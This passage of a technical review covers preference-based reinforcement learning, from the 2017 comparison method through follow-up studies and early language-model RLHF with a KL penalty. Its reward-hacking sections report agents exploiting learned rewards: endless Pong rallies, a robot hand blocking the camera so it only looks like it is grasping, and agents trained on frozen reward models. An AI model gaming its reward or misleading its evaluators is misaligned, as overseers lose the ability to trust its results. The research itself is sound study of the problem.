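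The PEBBLE paper compared its method with Preference PPO, its own version of the 2017 method with PPO as the learning algorithm. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons from an oracle did as well as SAC with the true reward. Preference PPO fell short of PPO with the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. This is not a failed replication of the 2017 result, in which 700 comparisons were nearly enough to match training on the true reward, because the PEBBLE experiments used different tasks, from the DeepMind Control Suite, and a different learning algorithm.

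The savings in feedback were much smaller for robots that handle objects. To teach a simulated arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE between 2,500 and 50,000 comparisons, all from an oracle. The 50-comparison backflip has the same weakness as the original backflip, since the authors did the rating and the evidence is a video.

Most of these results come from experiments with a rater that never makes a mistake. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of tests for preference learning, replaced this perfect oracle with several imperfect ones. One gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, the top of the range Ibarz and colleagues measured in people. Another chose randomly, with probabilities set by the Bradley–Terry formula. PEBBLE and Preference PPO often performed poorly with these two. On the four-legged robot, an oracle that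 called close pairs a tie was more useful than one that always picked a winner, which suggests that the 2017 team was right to give its raters a "tie" button.

B-Pref also tested something close to the 2017 allowance for random answers. Lee and colleagues replaced each label *y* with 0.9*y* + 0.05 and found only marginal gains on Walker with the oracle that made mistakes. But Christiano and colleagues had adjusted the model's prediction instead, which makes a difference when a rater contradicts a confident model. When the clips' summed rewards differ by 10, the 2017 version reduces the loss on a wrong answer from 10 to about 3, while the softened label reduces it only to 9.5. The 2017 version may therefore still be useful.

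More recent work has tried to use raters' time more efficiently. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface that shows the rater all the recent behaviour sorted into clusters. The rater selects two groups of clips and says which group is better. The program turns each decision into several pairwise comparisons in which every clip appears at least once, so comparing a group of eight with a group of five produces eight pairs. The researchers took the 2017 backflip as their model and taught Hopper a double backflip from 1,032 pairs in 34 minutes. They also taught Half-Cheetah to stand up and Walker to do the splits, each from about 600 pairs in 35 to 40 minutes.

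In a simulated version of this study, choosing groups from the overview led to final scores averaging 69 percent higher than with ordinary pairs across six tasks. Much of that gain came from the larger number of pairs. When the researchers gave every method the same number of pairs, the advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The simulated rater also chose its groups using the true reward, which a real rater can't see.

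In *LEMUR* (2026), two raters each made 200 comparisons for a Cheetah robot in under 30 minutes. One wanted it to run fast, and the other wanted calm movement with little effort. The method learned a set of policies from their comparisons, including one that balanced the two preferences. The raters were the paper's authors, and the paper notes that the experiment doesn't test how non-experts would do.

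| Work | Behaviour | Comparisons | Rater's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Hopper backflip | 900 | under an hour |
| Lee and colleagues (PEBBLE) | Hopper backflip | 50 | an hour at most |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | Hopper double backflip | 1,032, from group choices | 34 minutes |
| *LEMUR* | Cheetah running fast or calmly | 200 per rater | under 30 minutes |

The number of comparisons has fallen much further than the time people spend on them. In 2017, 700 comparisons for a robot took 35 to 60 minutes, while LEMUR used 200. All the raters in the table were researchers on the project.

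Other recent experiments have also used small numbers of labels. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a new method with PEBBLE, using 100 labels for Walker and 1,000 for an arm that opens a door. The method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) learns from recorded behaviour. Its performance on Walker declined gradually as the number of labels fell, and with fewer than 500 it was slightly worse than a baseline, but always within 10 percent. Wrong labels caused a noticeable drop only when they reached 20 percent of the total.

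Low label counts are easier to reach with a perfect rater. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for robot arms, used a program as the rater to save time, and describes results from such a set-up as an upper limit on performance. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its method with both human labels and a program's. With human labels, it scored slightly higher on recorded Hopper data (109.3 against 105.7) but lower on two sets of Walker data (59.4 against 66.3, and 90.8 against 108.1). The average over all seven datasets fell from 78.6 to 75.5. As in 2017, human labels usually worked about as well as the program's and sometimes clearly worse.

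Another approach is to make the comparisons easier. *DAPPER* (2025), which teaches four-legged robots to walk, selects pairs of clips that a person should be able to tell apart. The 2017 system selected the pairs on which its reward models disagreed, regardless of whether a rater could see the difference.

Progress also depends on what researchers measure. With 1,000 comparisons from an oracle on a walking task, Merk and colleagues' method reached 88 percent of the score that PPO got with the true reward, while Preference PPO reached 77 percent. On the drone task, the figures were 88.4 and 55.2 percent. But the drone scores were based on a hand-written reward, and Merk and colleagues had found that this sort of reward agreed with people only 60.7 percent of the time.

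Some researchers have replaced the human rater with pretrained models. According to *MAPL* (2026), this is now often done in work on robots, mostly for handling objects. Walking robots have received less attention because they have to satisfy several goals at once. MAPL combines several pretrained models, each of which scores one aspect of the movement, such as speed, stability or smoothness. These labels take no human time, so they are weak evidence of how few comparisons a person would need to make.

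## Failures already visible: reward hacking and misjudged behaviour

In most of the 2017 experiments, an agent that earned more from the reward model also played or moved better. In a few cases it earned more while doing something nobody wanted. This is reward hacking, the same problem as the boat that circled a lagoon for points. The 2017 paper, the two announcements and the 2018 follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues describe several such cases, which have four causes:

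- The reward model gives wrong rewards in situations that no rater has judged.
- The clip misleads the rater about what the agent did.
- The rater sees what happened but rewards something other than the task.
- The training set-up makes the wrong behaviour pay.

More comparisons are a good remedy for missing labels and a poor one for the other three causes.

### Situations that no one has judged

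Christiano and colleagues tested offline feedback by collecting all the synthetic oracle's comparisons at the beginning of training. On Atari this meant about 5,000 comparisons, nearly as many as the full system used, but the agents did poorly. In Pong they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

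The oracle makes no mistakes, so every label was right. The trouble lay in which situations the labels covered, and the steps were probably these:

1. An untrained Pong agent moves its paddle at random and misses most balls. Its clips show many lost points and hardly any won ones.
2. From these clips, the reward model learns that letting the ball past is bad. It learns little about scoring.
3. The agent trains on these rewards and learns to return the ball. It now spends its time in rallies, which the untrained agent almost never produced.
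4. The reward model still outputs a number for every frame of a rally, but no comparison has ever checked those numbers.

The paper attributes the failure to a shift in the "occupancy distribution", which describes how often a policy visits each situation. If $d_\pi(s)$ is how often policy π visits situation *s*, then a reward model that is accurate for the untrained policy π₀ need not be accurate for the trained one:

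$$\text{small } \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi_0}}\big[\,|\hat r(s) - r(s)|\,\big] \quad \not\Rightarrow \quad \text{small } \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}\big[\,|\hat r(s) - r(s)|\,\big]$$

Reinforcement learning makes this worse than an ordinary problem of unfamiliar data. Even if the predicted rewards in unjudged situations are too high as often as they are too low, the agent doesn't sample those situations evenly. It moves towards the ones with the highest predicted reward, and so towards those where the prediction is too high.

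The paper and DeepMind's announcement explain the rallies slightly differently. According to the paper, the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. If losing a point gives a reward of −1 and everything else gives 0, winning a point is worth no more than continuing the rally, so the agent has no reason to try to win. In the announcement, Leike and colleagues write that the reward model can predict too much reward in situations without feedback, which makes hitting the ball back and forth better than winning or losing a point. If each frame of a rally earns a little reward, the agent loses reward by winning a point, because the rally stops until the next serve. Both errors could have been present at once.

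Online feedback corrects these errors. Once the agent plays long rallies, the clips show them, and a rater who sees one next to a won point will pick the won point. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback needs to be "intertwined" with reinforcement learning rather than collected once beforehand.

### A hand in front of the camera

In its announcement, OpenAI describes another failure, which doesn't appear in the paper. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

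The raters judged flat video, in which a hand in front of an object can look the same as a hand grasping it. When a rater preferred a clip of a hand that was only in front of the object, the reward model learned to give that image a high reward. Placing the hand between the camera and the object is presumably easier to learn than grasping, so the agent found that first, and the raters' approval reinforced it.

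Here the labels covered the situations the agent visited. More comparisons wouldn't have helped, because raters would have approved of the new clips for the same reason as the old ones. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could easily estimate depth.

This worked because someone had noticed the trick. Raters who see only the clips can't notice it, so someone has to find it another way, such as by looking from another camera angle. The team could drop the torque penalty from the robot benchmarks because raters couldn't see it. In the grasping task, raters couldn't see whether the robot had grasped the object, and that couldn't be dropped because it was the goal.

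OpenAI shows an animation of the behaviour and says that it "addressed this particular problem", but doesn't give the number of comparisons or runs, or say how well the robot grasped afterwards. This is enough to establish that the method can produce the behaviour, but not how often it does. More generally, OpenAI says the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviours look correct.

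### Labels that teach a different goal

Raters can also teach the agent something other than the task even when they see clearly what happened. The best evidence comes from a 2018 paper by Ibarz and colleagues, who combined comparisons with demonstrations in nine Atari games. Six of the games came from the 2017 paper, and the other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are very hard to explore without help.

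An expert game tester recorded three to nine games of each title. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings, then trained on a reward model much as in 2017. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them on clips from the imitating agent, and other runs used half, a quarter or a sixth as many. In some runs the program also created labels without a rater, by pairing each early clip of the agent with a clip of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

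Combining demonstrations with about 1,000 comparisons was enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The agents also outscored the expert in Enduro and Pong, though the Pong expert was easy to beat, losing by an average of eight points. Demonstrations mattered most in games that are hard to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent made no progress with comparisons alone.

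Most of these runs used the synthetic oracle, but Ibarz and colleagues also used labels from contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. The contractors' labels gave similar results to the oracle's in most games, better results only in BeamRider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

To find out why, the researchers plotted the learned reward against the true score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the two differ only by a scale factor and a constant, the points lie on a straight line. In those three games, the rewards learned from human labels didn't match the score in this way.

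In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent became passive because the rater marked down deaths. The rater presumably wanted the character to explore without dying. But if most of the informative comparisons involve deaths and few involve discoveries, the reward model learns mainly that death is bad, and the agent can avoid dying by staying still.

In Pong and Breakout, the raters gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. This sometimes made dropping the ball worthwhile for the agent, because the restart gave it an easy hit. The wording of the raters' instructions may have contributed. The 2017 instructions for Breakout begin with "hit the ball with the paddle" and only then mention breaking blocks, although hitting the ball earns nothing in itself. Ibarz and colleagues don't print their own instructions for each game, so their raters may have seen different wording.

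These raters were trying to help by rewarding steps toward the goal, as a programmer does with reward shaping. Ibarz and colleagues had expected this to be useful in games that are hard to explore. They analysed the labels and found that the rater did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. But this produced what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Earlier methods that used human feedback directly as reward had the same problem with positive reward cycles.

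To test whether rater mistakes were the cause, Ibarz and colleagues made the oracle give wrong answers at different rates. At 5 to 10 percent, the rate they had measured among their contractors, the errors did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. Either the punished deaths or the wrong labels could therefore explain the result in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes alone are an unlikely explanation for the results in Pong and Breakout.

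Online feedback continued throughout these experiments but didn't correct the problem, because a rater who values hits will keep valuing them in each new batch of clips. Learning from comparisons saves people from writing a formula, but they can still choose a poor stand-in for the goal, as the designers of the boat race did.

### When the training set-up makes the wrong behaviour pay

In Seaquest, an agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when the reward is roughly right. Ibarz and colleagues removed the episode ends, and as a result their submarine never came up for air. A worked example shows how this change affects which behaviour yields the most reward.

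Suppose shooting enemies earns an average reward of 0.05 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, all future shooting is then worth 5. If surfacing takes 30 steps, or two seconds, during which the agent can't shoot, the delay reduces that value by about 1.3, to 3.7.

| | Value if the agent surfaces | Value if it runs out of air |
|---|---|---|
| Running out of air ends the episode | 3.7 | 0 |
| The game restarts, with a penalty *p* | 3.7 | 5 − *p* |

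If the episode ends, the agent loses all its future reward, so surfacing is well worth the delay. Standard Atari training uses this effect by treating each lost life as an ending. If the game restarts instead, surfacing is the better choice only when the penalty exceeds 1.3. Ibarz and colleagues used a penalty too small to outweigh the reward from the extra shooting.

The numbers in the table are illustrative, but the agents' scores fit the explanation. With the full schedule and the automatic labels, the agent averaged 500 points in Seaquest, while the same algorithm trained on the true score reached 12,400. The missing endings explain only part of this gap, because the agent trained on the true score also saw that score at every step, and comparisons convey the size of rewards poorly.

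A rater can do little about this, since the instructions say to judge only the clip. A clip of a submarine shooting three enemies counts as good even if the air is about to run out. The programmer has to choose the penalty for the end of the game, which brings back a little of the hand-written reward that the method was meant to replace.

### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also ran a more direct test of reward hacking. They took the reward model from the best of their successful runs with the full label schedule, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. One might expect the new agent to do better than the original, which had to start with a crude reward model.

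The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The researchers' plots for these three games show the total predicted reward rising sharply during training while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model.

Part of the explanation is that the reward model gets the timing of rewards slightly wrong, since it also rewards the frames just before a success. Over 1,000 steps of normal play this makes little difference, because a real reward soon follows each early one. But if the model rewards approaching a treasure, an agent could repeatedly approach it and back away without ever picking it up. Ibarz and colleagues say that this looser match with the real reward over short intervals makes the model hackable where an agent can exploit badly timed rewards.

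The expert's demonstrations helped greatly in all three games. Two of the games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, also produced many ties, which left the reward model with little information.

When the old agent trained together with the reward model, people or the oracle could close such loopholes. Once a useless behaviour became common, it appeared in the clips and received bad labels, and the next version of the reward model gave it less reward. Ibarz and colleagues compare this with adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples designed to fool it. They also saw the true score drop while the predicted reward rose during online training, especially with noisy labels, but the drops were temporary. They found persistent hacking only when the feedback was frozen, and concluded that keeping a person in the loop "is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games".

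The experiment supports only the conclusion that online feedback repairs errors that appear in the clips and that the rater recognises. Agents dropped the ball in Pong and stood still in Montezuma's Revenge even with online feedback. This is also reward hacking by the usual definition, but Ibarz and colleagues treat these cases separately, as misalignment between the rater's reward and the game's.

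Loopholes also take time to fix. In the runs with human raters, people labelled clips about every six hours, during which the agent took about 1.2 million steps. The schedule's formula also reduced the labelling rate from about 50 comparisons per 100,000 steps near the start to about five near the end. A loophole that the agent found late would therefore get only a handful of new labels, added to nearly 6,800 older ones. The paper doesn't report whether any late loopholes went uncorrected.

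### Better agents with worse reward models

A more basic question is whether online feedback produces a good reward model or only a good agent. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) focused on the frozen-model test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the agent trained alongside the reward model the sampler, and the new agent trained on the finished model the relearner.

Their main experiment used the Half-Cheetah robot and 2,000 comparisons, made in 50 rounds of 40 by a program whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers varied how much the sampler trained between rounds, from 20,000 steps (1 million in all) to 160,000 (8 million). For each setting they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each finished reward model, 50 in total.

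More training improved the samplers but worsened the relearners, so the reward models behind the most successful agents were the least effective for training new ones.

With 8 million steps the sampler became good early, so most of the comparisons were between clips of good running. With 1 million steps the clips ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model from the 8-million-step run fits the high-scoring region too closely and gives poor guidance to a new policy, which starts far from that region. The sampler doesn't have this problem because it is already past the situations a new policy encounters.

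If they are right, the 2017 Atari system may have been especially vulnerable to this problem. By the end of a run, its reward model no longer trained on any labels from the untrained policy, where a new agent would have started. Christiano and colleagues don't report training a new agent with the finished reward model.

In a second experiment, a wall with a narrow gap divided a 20-by-20 grid into an inside and an outside room. The agent earned reward for staying inside. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the outside room had few labels, and a single reward model often assigned it spuriously high rewards. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.

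Averaging helps because the five networks make different errors where they have no data. If the errors were independent, averaging would shrink their typical size by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and a false reward would be less likely to exceed the real ones. The samplers did about equally well with one model or five. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the 2017 ensemble, so their frozen reward models were single networks. This may have contributed to the collapse, though they didn't test it.

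McKinney and colleagues note that both tasks are simple and that it isn't clear the same mechanism explains the failures in Atari. In another, smaller grid, training the sampler for longer did not noticeably harm the relearners. They also accept that a fragile reward model may not matter to someone who needs only the trained agent, and only in the environment where it trained. In that case, they argue, one should call the method "preference-based policy learning" and not claim to have learned a reward. The fragility matters once a developer wants to train a larger or newer agent on the same reward model.

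### High accuracy and wrong behaviour

When a reward model is trained for a single Atari game or robot, the natural check is how well it predicts comparisons it hasn't seen. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that this check can reveal little. Causal confusion means that a model relies on something that is only correlated with the real cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right, so an agent can confuse running to the right with getting the coin.

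Tien and colleagues used three robot tasks: Reacher, the arm task from 2017; Feeding, where a robot brings food to a person's mouth with a spoon; and Itch Scratching. They generated 324 trajectories by adding different amounts of random action to an expert policy, and an error-free program compared every pair, which gives 52,326 comparisons. They then trained an agent on the learned reward and another on the true one. The results are averages of three runs:

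| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A bad result like this could mean that the agent had failed to maximise a good reward. To rule that out, the researchers scored both agents' behaviour with the learned reward. In Reacher the failing agent scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, and the failing agent also scored higher in the other two tasks. The failures therefore came from the learned reward, not the learning algorithm.

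The Reacher arm folded itself up and spun very fast. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the reward model learned this correlation. The data included no examples of an arm spinning that fast, so no comparison had limited the effect. In Feeding, nearly all the example trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

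Both failures come from missing labels, as in the Pong rallies, but they occurred with about ten times as many comparisons as the Pong test used. More labels can't make up for a lack of variety in what they cover.

Small amounts of label noise made the agents do far worse, even though accuracy on unseen comparisons stayed as high as before or higher. The noise came from a simulated rater who erred as the Bradley–Terry model describes, and fewer than 3 percent of the labels were wrong. In the Feeding task, when the researchers hid the information about the food from the reward model, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4 percent of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without that information. The spilling robot resembles the robot hand in OpenAI's example, except that here the reward model, rather than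 the rater, lacked the crucial information.

Online feedback did not solve this when Tien and colleagues tried it in an appendix. Starting from the existing comparisons, they took ten new trajectories from the latest policy, had the program compare them with each other and with the old ones, and trained both the reward model and the policy further. They repeated this 50 times. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the agent's true performance stayed poor.

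This is the most direct evidence against the conclusion of Ibarz and colleagues, because the labels were online and the rater made no mistakes. But the test was preliminary, and its differences from the 2017 method may matter. The reward model began with many comparisons of an expert's behaviour, and the program compared whole trajectories, not short clips. In the 2017 Reacher experiment, training with 700 comparisons, almost all of the learner's own behaviour, came close to the result of training on the true reward. It may be easier for online feedback to keep a new reward model from going wrong than to correct one that already fits a large dataset well.

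They also tried to keep the agent near the situations in the training data by penalizing KL divergence from that data. A separate network estimated the divergence, but the agent learned to exploit that network as well, and its performance got worse.

### Online feedback on tasks with known loopholes

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) is a more recent test, using four tasks that researchers had designed to show reward hacking: setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, giving insulin to a simulated patient, controlling autonomous cars on a motorway, and watering tomatoes on a grid. Each has a plausible hand-written reward with a loophole. In the traffic task, for example, a reward for average speed leads the autonomous cars to block the on-ramp so that other cars can't join and slow the traffic.

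One method the paper tested was a version of the 2017 system that ignored the hand-written reward and learned from online comparisons alone. It had five reward models and picked the pairs on which those models disagreed most. In the pandemic, traffic and tomato tasks, its performance fluctuated or got worse as it received more comparisons. The paper attributes this to small changes in the reward that cause large changes in what the agent does.

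Ibarz and colleagues had seen similar drops and regarded them as temporary. But in a real application there is no true score to plot, so a developer couldn't tell whether a run had ended at a high point or during a drop.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2017 method. The simulated rater compared whole trajectories, which last 5,760 steps in the insulin task, while Christiano and colleagues used clips of 15 to 60 steps. A label for a whole trajectory makes it much harder to work out which moment was good, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this caused the noise in their results. They chose whole trajectories because people's judgements of short clips don't follow the sum of rewards very well.

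Their own method keeps the hand-written reward and learns a correction *g* to add to it:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Here *s* and *s′* are the situations before and after the action *a*. The simulated rater compares the current agent's behaviour with a second policy's, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. If the hand-written reward already ranks a pair of trajectories correctly, the training procedure keeps *g* near zero. If it ranks them wrongly, the procedure mostly lowers the worse trajectory's reward and leaves the better one's unchanged. This suits the typical loophole, in which the hand-written reward is too high for one bad behaviour.

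The method matched or beat the 2017-style system in all four tasks, and was much steadier in the three where that system had been unsteady. The researchers then repeated the test of McKinney and colleagues by training new agents on the repaired rewards, and these agents did reliably well. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, longer training gave the same or better results. In the insulin task, agents trained for longer than those used during the repair eventually got worse, so the reward still contained errors that longer training could expose, despite repeated rounds of comparisons.

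## The first language-model versions, 2019 to 2022

In September 2019 Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, three of the 2017 paper's six authors, published a version of the method for text with five colleagues at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on web pages. Such a model writes by drawing one token at a time from its own predictions, so it is already a policy, with the text so far as the observation and the next token as the action.

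"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) trained a language model on two kinds of task. The first was to continue a book excerpt with 24 tokens that raters would find either "positive and happy" or "vividly descriptive". The second was to summarise news articles or Reddit posts. Raters picked the best of four outputs rather than the better of two, because judging two more takes little extra time once someone has read the passage. A reward model was trained to predict their choices, and PPO, the successor to TRPO, was used to train the language model on the reward model's scores.

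On the style tasks, raters preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these four-way choices to plain GPT-2 on 88 percent of excerpts for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description. Training on 20,000 choices gave about the same results. For the summaries, the team collected 60,000 choices, with odder results, as described below.

### Translating the parts

| | Robots and Atari, 2017 | Language models, 2019 to 2022 |
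|---|---|---|
| What raters compare | Two clips of one to two seconds | Two or more whole responses |
| Where the items start | Usually different situations | The same prompt |
| Environment | A game or physics simulator | A prompt, after which the model only writes |
| Reward | A number at every step | One score for the whole response |
| Discount factor | 0.99 (Atari), 0.995 (robots) | 1 in the 2019 and 2020 papers |
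| Starting policy | Random network | Pretrained language model |
| Algorithm | A2C or TRPO | PPO with a KL penalty |

The preference formula stayed almost the same. The single score *r*(*x*, *y*) that the reward model gives to a response *y* to a prompt *x* replaces the sum of predicted rewards over a clip. For choices among four options, Ziegler and colleagues extended the formula so that the probability of picking an option is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each of the four scores.

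The 2017 model relied on the awkward assumption that a rater's opinion of a clip was the sum of opinions about its steps. Scoring the whole response removes that assumption, so a summary's score can reflect a contradiction between its first and last sentences.

Giving each response a single score also removes the problem that the reward's undetermined constant caused when episodes varied in length, because the constant is added only once, however long the response is. The constant matters again only if a programmer combines the learned scores with a hand-written one. Ziegler and colleagues gave a flat −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place, which was meaningful only because they had normalised the learned scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's outputs.

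The drawback is that the reward model no longer shows which moment was good. The learning algorithm has to determine which tokens contributed to the score, and without discounting, the first token gets as much credit as the last. This is manageable because the episodes are short. A Reddit summary in the 2020 work had fewer than 48 tokens, while an Atari game runs to thousands of steps.

Prompts also gave the two items in a comparison the same starting point, which Christiano and colleagues had given up. A program can give a language model the same prompt repeatedly, so raters compare two answers to one question and don't have to allow for one agent having faced a harder situation.

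The language-model versions have a simpler environment than the Atari and simulated-robot experiments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls its environment a bandit environment, meaning that each choice earns one reward and has no later consequences. The model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. The model never has to deal with unexpected events during the episode, such as an opponent's moves in Pong.

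### Why the starting point mattered

An agent could start from random play in Pong because moving its paddle at random occasionally hits the ball. Random text is far less likely to contain anything useful. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10¹¹³ strings of 24 tokens, nearly all of them noise. A rater shown four strings from an untrained network would have no basis for choosing between them, so the reward model would have nothing to learn from. Ibarz and colleagues had met a milder form of this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent made no progress from comparisons alone and needed recordings of expert play to get started. Pretraining on web text serves the same purpose as those recordings, on a much larger scale.

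Pretraining helped the reward model as much as it helped the policy. In 2017, the reward model had to learn both to recognize the ball and to judge what was happening to it from the same 5,500 comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues started theirs as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a score. It could already distinguish features of text, so the comparisons only had to teach it which ones people liked. That is probably why 5,000 comparisons were enough for a network with hundreds of millions of parameters. The share of output that people judged also seems similar to 2017. The 5,000 comparisons covered 20,000 continuations, or 1 percent of the two million generated during training.

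Starting from a pretrained model also meant that the method added little computation. Ouyang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning on their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain it.

### The KL penalty

Starting from a good language model creates something to lose. Reinforcement learning will trade away grammar, or the subject of the passage, for a slightly higher score. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a cost for departing from the original model, a device they credit to Natasha Jaques and her co-authors, who had used it in 2017 with rewards based on music theory and in 2019 on dialogue. With ρ for the original model and π for the one in training, the reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is

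$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm is large when the new model is far more likely than the old one to write *y*. Its average over the new model's responses is the KL divergence from ρ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. For the news summaries, β was 0.1. If training made a summary 22,000 times more likely, the logarithm would be 10 and the penalty 1, the same as a drop of one standard deviation in the learned score.

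One can write down the best policy under this reward exactly:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the pretrained model gives a cheerful ending 10 percent of the time and a gloomy one 90 percent, and the cheerful one scores 1 point more. With β at 0.5, the best policy writes the cheerful ending 45 percent of the time, and with β at 0.1, almost always. But even at 0.1, a string that was 10³⁰ times less likely than an ordinary sentence would need a score about 7 points higher to become as likely. With the penalty, training mostly reweights text the pretrained model could plausibly have written, and anything else needs a much higher score.

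Splitting the divergence into two parts shows why it does more than the entropy bonus of 2017:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\ln \rho(y \mid x)\big]$$

*H* is the entropy of the policy, so penalising the divergence rewards variety, as the older entropy bonus did. The remaining term rewards text that is likely under the original model. Ziegler and colleagues printed samples from a model trained without the penalty, and the cheerful continuations are runs such as "easily easily easily!" A model given only an entropy bonus also wrote gibberish. These are a few samples from one task with an artificial reward, but the failure is so complete that more samples would hardly change the conclusion.

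In the style tasks, the KL penalty was part of the goal, because raters judged only how cheerful or vivid a continuation was and the team relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason for the penalty, which is to keep the policy from writing text too unlike what the reward model saw in training. The Atari agents trained against frozen reward models had this problem, and they had no such penalty.

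When Tien and colleagues tried a KL penalty on robots, it failed because the agent exploited the network that estimated the divergence. Language models don't need such a network. The original model and the one in training both output a probability for every possible token, so a program can directly calculate the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for any response.

### Compared with TRPO's limit

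TRPO also restrained the policy with a KL divergence, but it measured the divergence between the policy before and after each update. This limited how much the policy could change in one update without limiting how far it could drift over many updates.

For the robot joint described earlier, a limit of 0.01 lets the centre of the bell curve move 0.14 standard deviations per update. After 100 updates in the same direction, the centre has moved 14 standard deviations, and the divergence between the first and last policies is 100, ten thousand times the limit for a single update. TRPO allows this, which is appropriate because the robot began with random movements that no one wanted to preserve.

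The language-model penalty measures the policy's divergence from the same ρ throughout training. For the cheerful continuations, Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 10 for the total divergence, about 0.4 per token. The program raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. This kept a policy that reached the target early from moving much further from ρ, however long it trained.

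Language-model training uses both PPO's clipping rule and a KL penalty. The clipping rule, set at 0.2 by Ouyang and colleagues, discourages any one update from changing a token's probability by more than about a fifth. The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point over many updates.

It is less clear how strong the penalty needs to be. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set their coefficient at 0.001. Their divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1. At a score difference of 0.1, people prefer the higher-scoring response about 52 or 53 times in 100. They thought the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". They also found that for much of training the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the divergence, so doubling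 the gain in reward quadrupled the divergence. Their explanation is that a small change δ to the policy raises the reward in proportion to δ, because the starting model has not yet been optimised for reward, while the divergence grows as δ².

The first models Ouyang and colleagues trained did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation. Raising the KL coefficient, which strengthens the penalty for moving away from the old model, greatly lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on the two tests they tried it on. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked better. Evidently, staying close to the old model on customers' prompts doesn't guarantee keeping its abilities on other tasks.

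### A sign error, and summaries that copied

During the style experiments, someone accidentally flipped the sign of the whole reward while reorganising the code. The same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the penalty still kept the model's English fluent while the learned score pushed it towards whatever raters liked least. Without the second flip, the model would probably have produced nonsense, because the reversed reward would also have favoured moving away from natural language.

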